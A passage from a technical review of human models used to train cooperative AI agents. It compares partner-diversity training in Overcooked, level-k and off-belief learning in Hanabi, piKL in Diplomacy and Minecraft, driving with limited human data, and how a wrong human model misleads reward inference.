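Agents that remembered a person's past actions did about as well as agents without memory. Laidlaw and Dragan had expected memory to bring a further gain, because an agent with memory should be able to adapt to a person if their past actions reveal their habits. They suspected that the agents with memory were harder to train.

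The proxy may also be part of the reason. It sees only the current situation, and it learned from several people's play mixed together. If half of those people always went clockwise and half always went anticlockwise, the proxy would choose a direction afresh on each trip. Its errors would be independent, as noisy rationality assumes and the policy distribution does not, and an agent would have few personal habits to remember. A test with real people would be more informative, but Laidlaw and Dragan did not run one. Their collaboration results are evidence against noisy rationality as a training partner, but only indirect evidence about how well an agent trained with it would help a person.

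If memory made no difference, the variety of training partners may explain most of the improvement. The agent trained with a different policy in every game, and Laidlaw and Dragan call their distribution "essentially an infinite population of policies".

### Training with many partners

Most of the leading methods in 2025 and 2026 train an agent with many different artificial partners, in many different kitchens, or both, without an explicit human model. They do this so that a real person is less likely to behave in a way the agent hasn't encountered in training. An influential early version is fictitious co-play, from 2021, where the partners are self-play agents from separate training runs, including half-trained copies that stand in for less skilled players.

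Training with varied partners worked better than training with human data in one kitchen and worse in another. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested nine agents with 80 people. In Counter Circuit, an agent trained with a varied population scored 76, and one trained with a human clone scored 54. In a harder kitchen, where players could make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish, the first agent scored 64 and the second 85. The paper's own method, GAMMA, trains a network to generate new partners. A version that used both simulated and human play scored highest in both kitchens, at 91 and 93, though its lead over the clone-trained agent in the harder kitchen was not statistically significant.

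*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., May 2026) proposed a way to make training partners differ more systematically. The method penalises a partner for coming near a particular state of the game, such as standing in a certain spot, so the partner has to find another way to make soup. The agent then trains with many such partners, each avoiding something different, and with copies of itself. Forty people played 60-second games with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. The state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered, and received the highest teamwork ratings.

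This table compares six of the agents. The middle column is each agent's average score over the five kitchens when it played with AI partners from other training runs of the same method. The last column is the average number of soups delivered per game with people.

| Training method | Score with AI partners | Soups per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
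| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| Varied population | 108 | 2.1 |
| Copy of itself with random errors | 126 | 2.6 |
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |

The second-best agent with people trained with a copy of itself that acted at random 30% of the time. That partner is close to a crude bounded rationality model, a competent player whose errors are independent and equally likely however much they cost. It is the same kind of error that Wright and Leyton-Brown added to level-k. The agent also had a component that predicted its partner's actions, which may account for some of its success. Still, the result suggests that independent errors can be good enough in a training partner even when they make for poor predictions. (Kang and colleagues also mix random actions into their own partners.)

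Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a set of self-play agents on thousands of computer-generated kitchens and saved versions of each agent from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with these partners in similarly varied kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the state of the game one step ahead, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move.

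Seventy-three people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. This is good evidence for the possibility Carroll and colleagues left open in 2019. But varying the kitchens was not enough by itself. In a simpler foraging game with new partners and new layouts, an agent trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as one also trained with varied partners.

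Other researchers train agents with partners that, like the commuter, deviate from good play in the same way every time. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives each training partner a hidden preference for certain events in the game, and trains an agent to work out how to respond from records of earlier games with the same partner.

### What does a high score mean?

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included an agent trained with noisy rationality, the policy distribution or a human clone. Their studies show that varied training works well with people, but not that it works better than training with a good human model. In Liang and colleagues' harder kitchen, the clone did better than the varied populations, which is one reason to keep the question open.

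A score also combines coordination with individual skill. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, rebuilt Cramped Room and had people play 20 games in a row with the same partner. Pairs of people improved steadily, while people paired with a self-play agent stayed at about the same level. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid whatever the person was learning. An agent with a poor model of its partner can therefore still get a respectable score in an easy kitchen. The human pairs' improvement is also a problem for most of the human models here, including the clones and the policy distribution, because they assume a person's way of playing stays fixed.

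Tests with AI partners are a poor substitute for tests with people. In Kang and colleagues' study, fictitious co-play did much better than the agent with the error-prone partner when both played with AI partners, but much worse when they played with people. Liang and colleagues chose not to use a human proxy to judge agents trained with a clone, because such agents can learn to exploit quirks that clones share. Results with people also vary between studies. Generating partners with GAMMA raised the varied population's score from 64 to 88 in Liang and colleagues' harder kitchen, but GAMMA delivered fewer soups than the varied population in Kang and colleagues' study. The kitchens and implementations differed, so a small lead in one study doesn't settle which method is best.

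Overcooked also tests only some of the uses of a human model. Everyone in the standard game wants to deliver soup, so the agent never has to infer the goal. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that training with a population doesn't produce a model that can predict people or infer what they want. Their point about prediction is weaker now, because Zhang and colleagues' agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely matched how much experience people said they had. But it learned this in a game with one fixed goal. To infer whether someone wants soup or a sandwich, an assistant needs to know how likely each action would be under each goal, and a high score in Overcooked is no evidence that an agent can estimate those probabilities.

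## Do agents trained on levels of reasoning cooperate well in Hanabi?

In the card game Hanabi, the best agents trained on levels of reasoning score about 23 out of 25 with independently trained copies of themselves, but less than 17 with a program that imitates people. Unlike Overcooked players, who can see the whole kitchen, Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so each has to work out what the other means by a hint. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy describe this kind of reasoning.

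### A game of expensive hints

Hanabi's deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. Together they build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card on the stacks. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand;
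- discard a card;
- play a card, which costs the team a life if it doesn't fit on a stack.

The team starts with three lives and eight hint tokens. Giving a hint uses a token, and discarding a card recovers one. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

Players have too few hint tokens to tell each other the colour and number of every card, so good players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose the red stack has reached 2, the other stacks are empty, and a player hints "3" to a partner who holds a red 3. Only two of the ten 3s in the deck are red, so if the partner takes the hint literally, the card has about a one in five chance of being playable. If both players understand that a hint means "play this now", the partner can play the card safely.

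Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on such conventions in 425 games from hanab.live. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the cards in view. The average chance was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the cards failed.

In Hanabi, self-play agents develop arbitrary codes, as they did in Ma and colleagues' card game. A "yellow" hint might come to mean "discard your oldest card". In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested self-play agents that scored 24.5 with themselves, 15.6 with copies from other training runs, and about 4 with a program that follows human players' conventions.

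### Levels as a recipe

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses levels of reasoning to train agents, not to describe people. Level 0 picks legal moves at random, and each later level is a neural network trained to respond best to the level below.

Training on levels of reasoning can work even if no one reasons this way. A random player's hints convey almost nothing beyond their literal content, so the level 1 agent has no private convention to learn. In principle, each level also determines the next, so two laboratories that start from the same level 0 should train compatible agents.

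A level-1 agent has little reason to give hints, because its random partner won't act on them. A level-2 agent's partner uses hints, so the level-2 agent should learn to give them. A level-3 agent can then learn to read hints that its partner chose for a reason. In the better of Cui and colleagues' two versions, levels 1 to 5 scored 4.0, 15.0, 20.0, 21.3 and 22.3 when each played with itself.

### One level at a time, or all at once?

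Cui and colleagues followed the recipe in two ways. The obvious one was to train each level for 24 hours, freeze it and start the next. The other was to train all five levels at once for 24 hours, regularly updating each level's partner to its latest version.

When the levels were trained one at a time, agents again developed private conventions. The level-5 agent scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20% of games with agents from other runs, compared with 0.4% with its training partner. Agents trained simultaneously scored 23.5 with their training partners and 23.2 with agents from other runs, and lost all their lives in less than 1% of games with either.

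Cui and colleagues' explanation is that a frozen partner has fixed quirks, which the next-level agent learns to treat as signals. A partner that is still learning keeps changing and is nearly random at first, so only the literal content of its hints stays reliable. To test this, they trained networks to guess hidden cards from a level-1 agent's actions. The guesses were worse when the actions came from ten versions of the agent saved during training than when all came from the finished agent.

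In effect, each level trained this way responds to a noisy version of the level below, so the method is somewhat closer to quantal level-k than to exact level-k. But the noise comes from partly trained partners rather than from quantal level-k's rule that worse errors are less likely.

### Why did the cognitive hierarchy do worse?

Cui and colleagues also trained a cognitive hierarchy, in which each level responds to a mixture of the levels below. In their last method, they trained the five plain levels together with an extra agent that learned a best response to all of them. They used this extra agent in the final tests.

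They simulated human players by behaviour cloning on 208,974 human games from the website Board Game Arena. The table gives average scores out of 25, using the fifth level of each hierarchy.

| Training method | With itself | With copies from other runs | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
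| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Best response to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |

(Other-Play shuffles the colours during training so that agents can't give any one colour a special meaning.)

The cognitive hierarchy did worse than plain level-k in every column, even though the two predict people about equally well in laboratory games and the cognitive hierarchy has the more plausible account of what people believe about each other. Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons for its worse results. About 74% of the fifth level's training partners came from levels 1 and 2, so it played much like a plain level-3 agent. Such a mixture of partners also makes hints less reliable, which discourages the agent from giving them.

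Mixing levels can't be the whole problem, because the best response to all levels also trained with a mixture and did best with the proxy. The weights seem to matter more. About 74% of that agent's training partners came from levels 4 and 5. In the laboratory, low levels get a lot of weight because many people choose without much thought in an unfamiliar game they play once. But a level-1 Hanabi agent scores about 4 when paired with itself, while the human pairs on hanab.live averaged 18.5. Weights that suit a laboratory population therefore give a Hanabi agent training partners who play far worse than most people it will meet.

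The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because every level of the cognitive hierarchy trained with a mixture, while only the extra agent did in the last method. Cui and colleagues also took the hierarchy's mean level of 2 from earlier work rather than fitting it to Hanabi, so a higher mean might have closed the gap.

### Levels that apply only to the past

Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses levels only to interpret a partner's past moves. A level-1 agent interprets those moves as if a random player had made them, but expects its partner to play sensibly from now on, so it has a reason to give hints. It scores about 21 when paired with itself, compared with 4 for a level-1 agent in plain level-k. Each later level interprets past moves as if the level below had made them. The drawback is that training needs a simulator that can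 generate imaginary situations.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared people with these agents at five levels of reasoning. They measured the convention gap, which is the failure rate expected from the literal content of hints minus the actual failure rate. The gap was 26 percentage points for people, and for the agents it rose from 1.6 at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

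Most of this difference came from one kind of hint, not from people being at a higher level overall. Experienced players sometimes hint at one card to tell their partner to play a different one, a move they call a finesse. When people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about another card, the chance of failure based on the literal content of the hints was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Agents did not learn the finesse at any level. On the conventions that people and agents shared, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The website's players publish the finesse and teach it to each other, and adding levels is unlikely to reproduce it.

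In the same experiments, a level-5 agent paired with a level-1 agent scored 19.3, less than two level-1 agents scored together. The level-5 agent overestimated its partner and kept treating colour hints as instructions to play. Cards it played right after a colour hint failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when it played with itself. Any two of levels 2 to 5 scored between 22.8 and 23.8 together, so the exact level hardly mattered once both players inferred more from hints than they literally said. The worst mismatch was with a partner whose hints were purely literal, as a human beginner's may also be.

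### The 2025 challenge

Researchers had tested their agents with different private proxies, which made results hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a common test with four proxies, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. They began with behaviour cloning on 147,621 games from hanab.live. The two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games played with copies of themselves, so the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clones' choices. This cut the failures to 0.1% of games or less. The finished two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves, a few percentage points less than the clones, and gave hints about as often as people do.

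Entrants receive 3,079 human games, 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player. They must register before playing 1,000 test games in each version, and the proxies stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train with them. An optional second task, scored by cross-entropy, is to predict people's moves. This table gives the main two-player baselines.

| Agent | Human games used | Score with proxies | Cross-entropy |
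|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | released games | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Clone with further self-play | released games | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Clone | released games | 2.1 | 0.86 |

The clone was the best of these at predicting people but the worst at playing with the proxies. It had too few games to learn from and usually lost all its lives. The best response to the clone predicted people very badly but was the second-best partner for the proxies. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset scored 22.6, close to the 22.8 that the proxies scored with each other. That score is inflated because this clone and the proxies learned from the same games, but it suggests that human data helps a lot when there is enough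 of it.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, scored 5.4 in the two-player game, or 9.9 when its prompt described the human conventions. In the three-player game it had the highest score, 14.6, but it played only 100 games and off-belief learning was not tested. None of the baselines used Cui and colleagues' method, so we don't know how well plain level-k would do with these proxies.

Chirra and colleagues tested newer agents with the two-player proxies in November 2026. They asked language models to write a program that plays Hanabi, sometimes giving them a description of the human conventions. In a hybrid version, they trained a neural network by self-play, with an extra reward for agreeing with the program. They also tested the agents with the Will-Hanabi bot, which players wrote to follow the same family of conventions.

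| Agent | With copies from other runs | With the 2025 proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

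High-entropy self-play rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proved that, in an idealised setting, enough of this reward makes every run arrive at the same policy. The resulting agents scored almost perfectly with each other but poorly with both human-like partners. Level-k training could have the same problem, because the argument for a shared level 0 shows only that agents trained the same way should be compatible, and people were not trained that way. The hybrid did best with both human-like partners because its designers told it which conventions people use.

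### How far does a proxy stand for people?

Agents trained with off-belief learning scored 19.7 with one human-like proxy and 5.2 with the other, so a good score with a single proxy is weak evidence about people in general. A score can also be low because the proxy is fragile. Level-4 off-belief agents scored 16.0 with Cui and colleagues' clone and about 20 with the 2025 proxies, which are more robust and imitate a different group of players.

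That group is unusual. The two-player games behind the 2025 proxies averaged 23.1 points, and everyone in them followed published conventions, so the proxies can't show how an agent would do with a beginner. They may not fully represent experts either. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human play kept the conventions that people share with trained agents but lost the ones specific to people, such as the finesse. The proxies take account of what has happened so far in a game, but they learned from games between people who already shared conventions, so they probably had few chances to learn how a person adjusts to a partner who doesn't share them.

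Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing in games with real people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes such a trial, in which 94 people played with a human partner and two artificial agents. Other researchers have run trials of piKL, a method that combines human data with planning. But nobody seems to have tested Cui and colleagues' level-k agents with people.

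The nearest evidence comes from 2,040 games that Markus Eger and colleagues published in 2017, in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents, drawn at random for each game. One agent, Outer, gave informative hints. Another, Intentional, chose hints to get the person to take a particular action. In Fukushima and colleagues' analysis, 34.4% of the cards people played with Outer failed, compared with 17.6% with Intentional, and the average score was 2.9 with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. Two participants supplied more than half of the human plays, but Intentional's error rate was still lower when the researchers excluded them. Even a simple model of how a person will act on a hint therefore seems to help a great deal, though 12.1 is less than half the maximum score.

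People also care about more than the score. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues in which people preferred rule-based partners to ones trained by reinforcement learning, even though the scores were similar.

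## Does adding human data to a rationality model make better assistants?

Noisily rational models can complete a task such as making a soup, but they tend to predict people's next actions badly. Behaviour clones tend to predict those actions well but can play badly, and the Hanabi clone that predicted people best usually lost all its lives. piKL combines the two approaches. In a Minecraft building game, it predicted people almost as well as a clone did and built as fast as they did. An assistant trained with it then helped real players, but the researchers didn't test whether an assistant trained with a different human model would have helped less.

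### Quantal response around a habit

piKL starts from a clone of human play, called the anchor, and shifts probability toward actions with higher payoffs:

P(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(Q(a) / T)

Here p₀(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, Q(a) is the payoff that a planning program expects from it, and T is the temperature. Temperature is the inverse of precision, so choices follow payoffs more closely as it falls. (Papers on piKL write the temperature as λ, the symbol used here for precision.)

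Suppose people habitually take action A 80% of the time and B 20%, but B is worth 1 and A is worth 0. At a temperature of 1, B's weight is 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, and A's is 0.8, so the predicted chance of B is about 40%. The table compares this with the ordinary logit rule, which ignores habits.

| Temperature | Chance of B with piKL | Chance of B with the logit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 20% | 50% |
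| 1 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 98% |

B becomes the likelier choice once the temperature falls below about 0.72. Above that, the habit outweighs the payoff.

This is Ortega and Braun's formula for a person with default probabilities, except that piKL takes the defaults from recordings. A uniform anchor gives the ordinary logit rule, so piKL is a quantal response centred on observed habits instead of on random choice. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL and made the same point about games. When every player has a uniform anchor, their algorithm converges to a quantal response equilibrium. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

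Recorded habits also help with duplicate options. If commuters take the red bus 25% of the time, the blue bus 25% and the car 50%, and all three are equally good, piKL predicts those shares, while the logit rule predicts a third for each. This only works if the recordings include both buses, and piKL gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the anchor, however valuable it is.

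### Diplomacy, chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues developed the method for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and both cooperate and compete. They used a version in which players can't talk. Their program took up to 30 likely moves for each player from a clone, then looked for an equilibrium in which each player balances payoff against staying close to the anchor. At a temperature of 0.1, it predicted people's moves about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of the clone. The same kind of search without an anchor also scored well but predicted people's moves much less accurately.

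In chess and Go, planning also improved the predictions. Jacob and colleagues added a tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves, to existing clones of human players. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated about 1100. The researchers suggest that planning improves predictions more for stronger players because those players plan further ahead. Although accuracy rose only slightly, the clone with search played much better, winning more than 85% of its games against the clone without it.

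### Building a house the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues used piKL as the human model in an assistance game based on Minecraft. The person builds a house from a transparent blueprint. The assistant can place and break blocks in the same 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but it can't see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one.

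The goal could be any of more than 10^400 houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant therefore can't list the goals and apply Bayes' rule to each one, as the kitchen robot did.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. Early guesses about an unknown house are usually wrong and lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action:

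1. A neural network looks at the game so far and predicts which block belongs in each position, and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future payoffs.
2. A tree search uses those predictions to simulate what could happen after each of the assistant's options, and picks an action.
3. After many games with a simulated person, the network adjusts its predictions to match the real blueprint and the person's real actions, and its suggestions to match what the search chose.

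When paired with a model trained to imitate people, this assistant built 27% of the house. The number of blocks its partner had to place or break fell from 200 to 158.

The human model matters at every step because the assistant learns what people's actions mean only by playing with the simulated person. For example, if that person always outlines the foundation before digging it, the assistant can learn to start digging when it sees an outline.

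### Eight models of the same builders

To choose a simulated person, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. They compared eight human models. Two learned to build from rewards alone. One used PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, which approximates noisy rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. Three were clones, trained to imitate the players in the solo games, the assisted games or all 18. The last three were piKL models that used those clones as anchors.

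The table shows the two payoff-based models, along with the clone and piKL models that used all 18 games. Cross-entropy is for people building alone, and the other columns give the share of the house that each model completed by itself.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
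| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | n/a | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the clone gave a typical human action a probability of about 15% and piKL gave it about 14%. Both are good predictions, because the game has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. A model that spread probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, which is better than the noisy rationality model's score.

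The clone was slow because its small errors added up. One wrong move can lead to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the clone's next prediction is likely to be worse. piKL can recover because its planner has the blueprint and can compute which actions lead back toward it.

The noisy rationality model also built much faster than people, so its precision was clearly too high for them. Laidlaw and colleagues describe no attempt to fit it to the players, a weakness the Overcooked test shared. The score of 12.23 therefore measures how badly a nearly optimal builder predicts people.

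They tuned how much weight piKL gives to habits. Less weight let it build 82% of the house in ten minutes but raised its cross-entropy to 2.28. More weight lowered the cross-entropy to 1.91 but cut the ten-minute figure to 65%. They chose a setting in between, partly because it matched people's speed, so the match is not independent evidence for the model. Still, adjusting this one number brought the share of the house piKL had built to within five percentage points of people's at 3, 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

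All three piKL models plan as though the assistant will stand still. They can react to the assistant's behaviour only through the clone, which may have learned some reactions from the assisted games. The models therefore leave out most of what a person might do to teach the assistant, such as the meaningful pause in the two-dish kitchen.

### Did the better human model make a better assistant?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, measured by how much of the house was finished and how many actions they saved. Those trained with the two payoff-based models did worst. A likely reason is that these models rarely misplace a block, so an assistant trained with one learns to treat every block as reliable evidence about the house.

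These tests favour the models trained on human data, because six of the eight simulated partners came from the same 18 recordings. An assistant trained with one of those six was therefore tested mostly with partners built from the same data as its training partner. The results are good evidence that an assistant trained with a nearly optimal builder copes badly with a more human one, but weaker evidence about which assistant real people would find most helpful.

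Of the assistants in the table, the researchers tested only the one trained with the piKL model with real people. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an imitation assistant and with an expert human player, in varying order. The imitation assistant was first trained on 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, and then trained to copy the expert helper in the recordings.

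Participants rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with it than when they built alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

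The imitation assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, so it might have done better with more data. The study also included no assistant trained with a plain clone or with noisy rationality, so we can't separate piKL's contribution from that of AssistanceZero's planning.

### Hanabi with novices and experts

The earliest large trials of piKL with human partners took place in Hanabi. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, began with a clone of about 240,000 online games and used piKL in three ways:

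- **To model people of different skill.** They generated games at several temperatures, with lower temperatures standing for stronger players, and trained a new human model on them. It scored between 21.8 and 22.7 with itself, depending on the temperature, while the original clone scored 19.7.
- **To train the agent.** The agent learned a best response to this model, with a small bonus for actions the clone considered likely. When two actions were almost equally good, it therefore chose the more human one.
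- **To avoid blunders during play.** Before each move, the agent ran a search that overruled its usual choice only if another move looked much better.

They compared this agent with an ordinary best response to the clone. In the first trial, 56 volunteers each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With the piKL agent |
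|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Both agents scored higher than the human experts overall. Each average has a standard error of more than a point, so the difference between the agents could easily be due to chance. The experts did very well with each other and badly with beginners, presumably because beginners don't know the conventions that experts rely on.

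Hu and colleagues expected piKL to help most with strong players, so they ran a second trial in which experts alternated between the two agents. Over 224 games, the piKL agent averaged 22.2 and the other 21.2 (p = 0.097). The piKL agent had a perfect score in 32% of its games, compared with 23% for the other (p = 0.058). Both results suggest a modest advantage for piKL, but neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

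Both agents learned from the same human data, so the trials measure the benefit of adding planning to a clone. They provide little evidence about how much a designer who already has a planner with a noisy rationality model would gain by collecting human recordings.

### How much human data is enough?

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in simulated driving. They trained cars by self-play to reach a destination without crashing or leaving the road, and penalised them for departing from a model trained to imitate human drivers. They varied how much human driving this model had learned from. The method is closely related to piKL, with the imitation model as the anchor that guides the agent's own behaviour during training. They then put each car among replayed recordings of real traffic and counted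 the collisions it caused.

| Human driving used | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% |

The best model trained mainly by imitation used 52 days of driving data and caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. Thirty minutes of human data also made the cars drive more like people. They kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions, whereas the cars trained without human data rushed through gaps.

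The training used more than thirty minutes of human data, because the road maps, starting positions and destinations also came from a large set of recorded traffic. The replayed drivers couldn't react to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the collision rate of the cars trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenarios.

Hanabi seems to need much more human data than driving. When trained on only the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, a clone refined by self-play did far worse with their human proxies than off-belief learning, which uses no human data. The researchers had made those proxies by applying the same method to their full set of games. Driving may need less data because its payoffs determine more of what to do. A driver who wants to avoid a crash needs only a few conventions, such as when to give way, but a Hanabi hint can mean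 almost anything until the players share a convention.

Where people have written down their conventions, a designer may be able to do without recordings of their behavior. Chirra and colleagues built a hybrid Hanabi agent whose anchor was a program that a language model wrote from a description of the conventions. The agent did better than off-belief learning with the same proxies. Programs written this way also used the finesse, which agents trained on levels of reasoning never learned, and each took at most two hours to produce. However, the tests used only artificial partners, and few people have written down their conventions for everyday tasks such as sharing a kitchen.

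Habits recorded in one setting may not carry over to another. They did carry over to new houses in Minecraft, where Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped the block types during training so that a clone couldn't tie a habit to a particular material. Without the swaps, the best clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41. Habits may carry over less easily to different people. Hu and colleagues suspect that their agents did less well with experts partly because few experts play on the website that supplied the recordings.

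None of these researchers tested an anchor from one task on another, and a record of where people put blocks seems unlikely to predict how they chop vegetables. For a new task, a designer can start with a uniform anchor, which makes piKL the same as noisy rationality, and replace it with a clone once there are enough recordings of people doing the task.

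## What does an assistant infer about goals when its human model is wrong?

An assistant with the wrong human model can become more certain of the wrong goal the longer it watches a person. This can happen in reward inference, which means working out what a person wants from what they do or say. When an assistant uses Bayes' rule to compare two possible goals, each choice the person makes multiplies the odds by the ratio of that choice's probabilities under the two goals. Both probabilities come from the human model, so if the model is wrong, each choice can shift the odds further toward the wrong goal.

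### A reward the person can't see

Suppose a person has tea on the counter and coffee at the back of a cupboard. The tea is worth 1 to them. The assistant knows the coffee is worth either 0 or 3 to them, and at first considers both values equally likely. The person doesn't know the coffee is there, so they take the tea every time.

The assistant assumes that the person knows about both drinks and is noisily rational, with λ = 1. Under that model, someone who gets nothing from coffee takes the tea 73% of the time, and someone who loves coffee takes it 12% of the time. Seeing the person take tea once multiplies the assistant's odds that the coffee is worthless to them by about 6, which makes it 86% sure. After three cups, it is over 99% sure. Under the right model, the person takes the tea whatever the coffee is worth to them, so the probability stays at 50%.

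This matters if the assistant can bring the person one drink. At even odds, coffee is worth 1.5 to them on average, which is more than the tea is worth. At 86%, coffee seems to be worth only about 0.4, so the assistant brings tea, which is a worse choice than it would have made without watching the person.

Lowering the precision delays the error but doesn't prevent it. At λ = 0.1, the assistant needs 30 cups of tea to become 99% sure, because it treats each choice as weaker evidence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses precision similarly when learning from people's comparisons of chatbot replies, and lets it vary with the context.

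The assistant also wrongly treats each cup as separate evidence. People tend to repeat a mistake for the same reason they first made it, as in Overcooked. An assistant that treated the three cups as one repeated decision would stop at 86%.

### Behaviour fits too many explanations

One possible remedy is to learn the person's goal and their biases together, from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function, which gives the value of every outcome to them, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A person who always takes the tea might:

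- want tea and choose well;
- want nothing and take tea by reflex;
- want to avoid tea and reliably do the opposite of what they want;
- want coffee and not know that there is any.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the assistant knows what the person would do in every situation.

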